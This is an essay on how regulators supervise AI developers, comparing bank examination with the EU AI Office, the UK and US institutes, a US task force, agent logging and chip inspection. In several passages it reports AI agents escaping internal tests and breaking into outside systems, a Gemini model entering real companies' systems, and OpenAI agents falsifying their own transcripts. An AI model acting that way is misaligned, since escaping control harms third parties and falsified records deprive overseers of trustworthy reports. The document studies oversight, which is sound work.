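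The enacted version drops both ideas. Passing an audit that meets the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. If the thermostat developer had passed one, it could tell a California jury so in a negligence case, and the customer could reply that the auditor never tested the software in a frost. The audit would help the developer less against a strict liability claim under the EU's product liability directive.

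## Public bodies that supervise AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Supervision combines continuing access to information about a company with the power to intervene in what it does. A licensing authority mostly decides once, before an activity starts, and an auditor compares a company with a standard at intervals. A supervisor keeps watching and can act on a problem that no standard mentions. For example, an auditor who finds that a test computer can reach the internet reports it, but a supervisor can also order the company to disconnect the computer.

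### What bank examiners see, and what they missed

Banking has the most developed version of this kind of supervision. In the United States, examiners visit most banks at least once every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have examiners who work there all year. They read loan files, internal risk reports and board minutes that shareholders never see. They rate each bank from 1 to 5 on matters such as capital, management and access to cash, and keep the rating secret so that a bad rating does not start a run.

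Bank examiners who find a weakness usually begin by privately telling the bank to fix it. If that fails, the regulator can issue a binding order, remove executives or limit the bank's business. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. The limit lasted until 2025. The Federal Reserve's complaint was about how people ran the company, so it did not need to find a defect in any account or loan.

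The same bank's case shows that placing examiners on site is not enough. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, later acknowledged that its examiners had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales staff. It did not penalise the bank until 2016.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 although its supervisors had seen much of the trouble coming. Its assets had tripled in two years, and it had invested heavily in bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses on its largest group of bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the roughly $16 billion in capital it held to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve's review found 31 open warnings about the bank, three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to improve its risk management, but the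 bank collapsed before they finished.

An examiner with similar access to OpenAI could have ordered it to stop the hacking tests after the trouble in early July 2026. A supervisor of several developers could also have warned one developer about an accident at another. But a bank examiner can compare $15 billion of losses with $16 billion of capital. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how close a developer is to losing control of a model, so an AI supervisor would have to act on weaker evidence than the bank supervisors who hesitated.

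### Five bodies with very different powers

No existing body has a bank regulator's combination of access and power over AI developers. The EU's AI Office comes closest.

| Body | Power over developers | Access to models | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict them and have the Commission impose fines | By law | About 125 staff |
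| EU national market surveillance authorities | Can inspect companies and withdraw AI systems from sale | By law, sometimes including source code | Varies; a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | By agreement with developers | More than 100 technical staff and around £66 million a year in 2025 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | By agreement with developers | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
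| US Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | None of its own | Four senior officials who also have other jobs |

The national authorities have the most extensive physical powers. Gardhouse and colleagues list unannounced inspections, entering business premises, and taking product samples to reverse-engineer. An authority can also ask other companies to block customers' connection to an AI system. However, these authorities mainly enforce the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises that system instead.

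### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office starts by requesting documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model, then require the provider to correct the problem, and in serious cases restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of 30 billion euros, the maximum fine is 900 million euros, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

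The European Commission's access to AI companies is weaker than a bank examiner's access to a bank. Mondaq describes powers to inspect premises and interview people in connection with AI systems built on a company's own model, but a prototype in a laboratory may not count as such a system. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Commission must rely on national authorities to use physical force against a company that refuses to cooperate. Those authorities have no power in California, where the most important laboratories are.

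Most of the information therefore comes from reports that providers write. They must send the Office their safety framework, and report on each model by the time they release it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such a report can be accurate at the time but miss how an AI agent behaves months later with new tools. The authorities must respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, but the Commission may choose whether to respond to one involving a general-purpose model.

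The Office also has sources of information that the developer does not control. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain about the provider, and a panel of independent scientists can send formal alerts about risks to the EU. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). That channel may prove the most useful of these for supervising internal tests, since OpenAI's own staff noticed the May escape there.

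### Four months of enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their break-ins before telling the public, according to officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The Commission's powers took effect a few days later.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models take effect |
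| 24 August | First formal requests for information |
| 9 October | Commissioner Henna Virkkunen convenes the scientific panel to discuss the incidents |
| 6 November | Specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives the companies' replies |
| Early December | The Commission considers opening formal proceedings |

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents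 model providers.

The Commission's questions became much more pointed in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report does not help much with an incident the company has not noticed, such as OpenAI's between 13 and 20 July.

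Google and Meta may need to answer similar questions. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after guessing credentials it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Virkkunen also listed Meta among the developers with such incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

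Early in December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

### Whether the powers reach a test

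The Commission will first have to show that the AI Act applies, because the break-ins grew out of internal tests. One official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act. They say the current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

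Under the Commission's reading, a model that escapes can fall under the law even if nobody ever sells it. That makes sense as policy, but a court may struggle to find support for it in a statute modelled on product law. A narrower argument looks safer. Both companies already sell general-purpose models, and Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from developing them as well as from selling them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was a commercial model at the time. Bloomberg's sources hinted at this approach when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

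### Too few people, and a reason to hesitate

Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140. They work in six units, some of which promote AI research or its social uses, so the number who supervise developers is well below 125. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole. METR, which focuses almost entirely on the risks of AI agents, has about 30 staff.

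It is unclear how much the Office's staffing has changed. The Associated Press reported in July 2026 that the Office was adding 38 people, but in October The New Indian Express still put the total at around 125. The recruits may not have arrived yet, they may have replaced people who left, or the figure of 125 may have been out of date.

Pay is part of the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff, converted into dollars. The AI Office offers senior specialists $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. In the European offices of leading AI companies, senior specialists earn $241,000 to $422,000 before any shares, and a few earn over $724,000. The Commission's rules also slow hiring and put pressure on managers to balance nationalities.

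Evaluating a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers, while the Act does not specify where the AI Office should get its computing power. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission says it is building secure environments for testing advanced models. It also needs access to the models themselves. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of the American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

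The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. This worries me more than the salaries alone would, because even a regulator with 300 engineers would achieve little if it were afraid to issue orders. Supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of expertise and still waited too long.

### The British and American institutes

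Britain set up its institute in 2023 to study the risks of frontier models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that the government chose not to regulate frontier development at the same time. The institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It relies on developers' permission to test models before release. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but it cannot make the company answer questions, delay the release or fix any problems.

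The institute's lack of power may have helped it get started. Developers can show it an unreleased model without handing evidence to a regulator, and its staff can concentrate on research instead of preparing cases. But it cannot compel a developer that refuses access, or that offers three days when the work needs three weeks. Ritchie and colleagues propose a separate regulator for the most advanced development, with broad principles that it could adapt as the technology changed. The government elected in 2024 had promised legislation, but in September 2026 a parliamentary committee was still calling for it.

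The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to their models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept the voluntary approach. Like the British institute, the center can advise but not give orders. Its work on methods includes a March 2026 report on the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after deployment.

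### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Cybernews' *Clayton put in charge of super intelligence task force* reports that the group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. It will also review how agencies find out about hacks and other incidents, and how they could respond better under existing powers.

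Clayton's group is a committee rather than a supervisor, though some of its members run agencies with real powers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Justice Department has since created its own task force, which coordinates AI cases and serves as the department's contact with the group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

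Clayton thinks existing law can handle much of the problem. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he pointed to consumer protection and product liability, and rejected a pause in development. He compared AI to aviation, where he said the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The new group likewise has to promote both AI and safety. But in 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the aviation regulator's duty to promote the industry because critics thought it conflicted with safety.

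According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. He knows that model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. But FINRA works under a statute and can expel a broker from the business, and a body that companies joined by choice would need some comparable threat.

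### Supervising AI agents in use

All these bodies look mainly at developers and their models. An authority supervising AI agents after release would also need to know which agent acted, what it did and whom to contact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes shared technical systems outside the agents to provide this information, much as the web relies on shared systems to prove that a bank's website is genuine.

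The thermostat software shows how they could work together. Suppose a thermostat accepts commands only from software with a registered identifier that names the developer, the heating company and an engineer on call. The software also attaches a digital signature, made with a secret key, that the thermostat can check, because a plain number would be easy to copy. If a command would let an occupied house freeze, the thermostat rejects it and alerts the engineer. The heating company logs the command and reports the incident to the authority, which checks whether the same software has done this elsewhere.

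If the software recorded the state of 10,000 homes every ten minutes, it would produce 1.44 million log entries a day, too many for anyone to read. A supervisor would search them for a pattern, such as occupied homes with the heating off when it was below zero outside. The company would also have to keep the logs where the software could not alter them, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts.

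These records would be quite invasive. A heating log shows when people sleep, go to work and leave for a holiday, and the log of an AI agent that reads email would reveal far more. The company could keep the logs, delete them after a few months, and show them to the authority only after an incident or with a court's permission. But then no record would remain of a slow failure that nobody noticed for a year.

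Identifiers also give power to whoever issues them. If banks and shops refused unregistered agents, a company that controlled the register could shut out a competitor, and a government could stop a critic's software from working. Even without a central register, a large shop could use identifiers to block its rivals' shopping agents, which is close to what Amazon wanted to do to Perplexity. Having several competing issuers and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, but it would also make it easier to find a careless issuer.

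Like Weinstock's digital dog tags, identifiers mostly help with agents whose owners are willing to be found, such as the heating company. A website can at least be cautious with agents that have no identifier.

Even a complete set of logs would be scattered among many companies. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that, as a start, the AI Office or another central body collect the information companies already have to report under the AI Act. They also point out that firms supplying an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories, so the company that knows which tool failed may have no duty to report it.

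### What an international inspector would inspect

A national supervisor has little power over a developer in another country. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

IAEA inspectors weigh uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with what the country has declared. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so if a country declares 100 kilograms and inspectors find 92, the missing plutonium could be enough to make one.

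The specialised chips that developers use for training are AI's nearest equivalent to plutonium. They are physical, few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. Suppose a treaty banned unapproved training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take thousands of years to reach that limit, but 20,000 of them could reach it in about five months.

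In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's declared records. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a banned run. If inspectors examine 150 chips at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.98^150) of finding the run, provided the fingerprints are reliable and the country has not hidden any chips from the register.

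Chips become a much poorer guide once a model has been trained. Unlike plutonium, a model can be copied onto a portable drive, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a banned run would need. Above all, counting chips does not show whether a developer can control its agents. A check of every chip at OpenAI in July would have found them all in the right place. To prevent that break-in, an international agency would have needed to inspect test environments and incident records, which governments would be reluctant to open to foreigners.

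The IAEA's record is also a reason for some caution. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while accepting inspections, which led the agency to seek wider access in the 1990s. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council but cannot stop it from building weapons. A treaty on AI would also depend on the United States and China, and either could veto any action the Council considered.

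The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Four days later, Cybernews reports, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. An incident channel can still be useful without an agreement on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, 24 years before they agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile sites.
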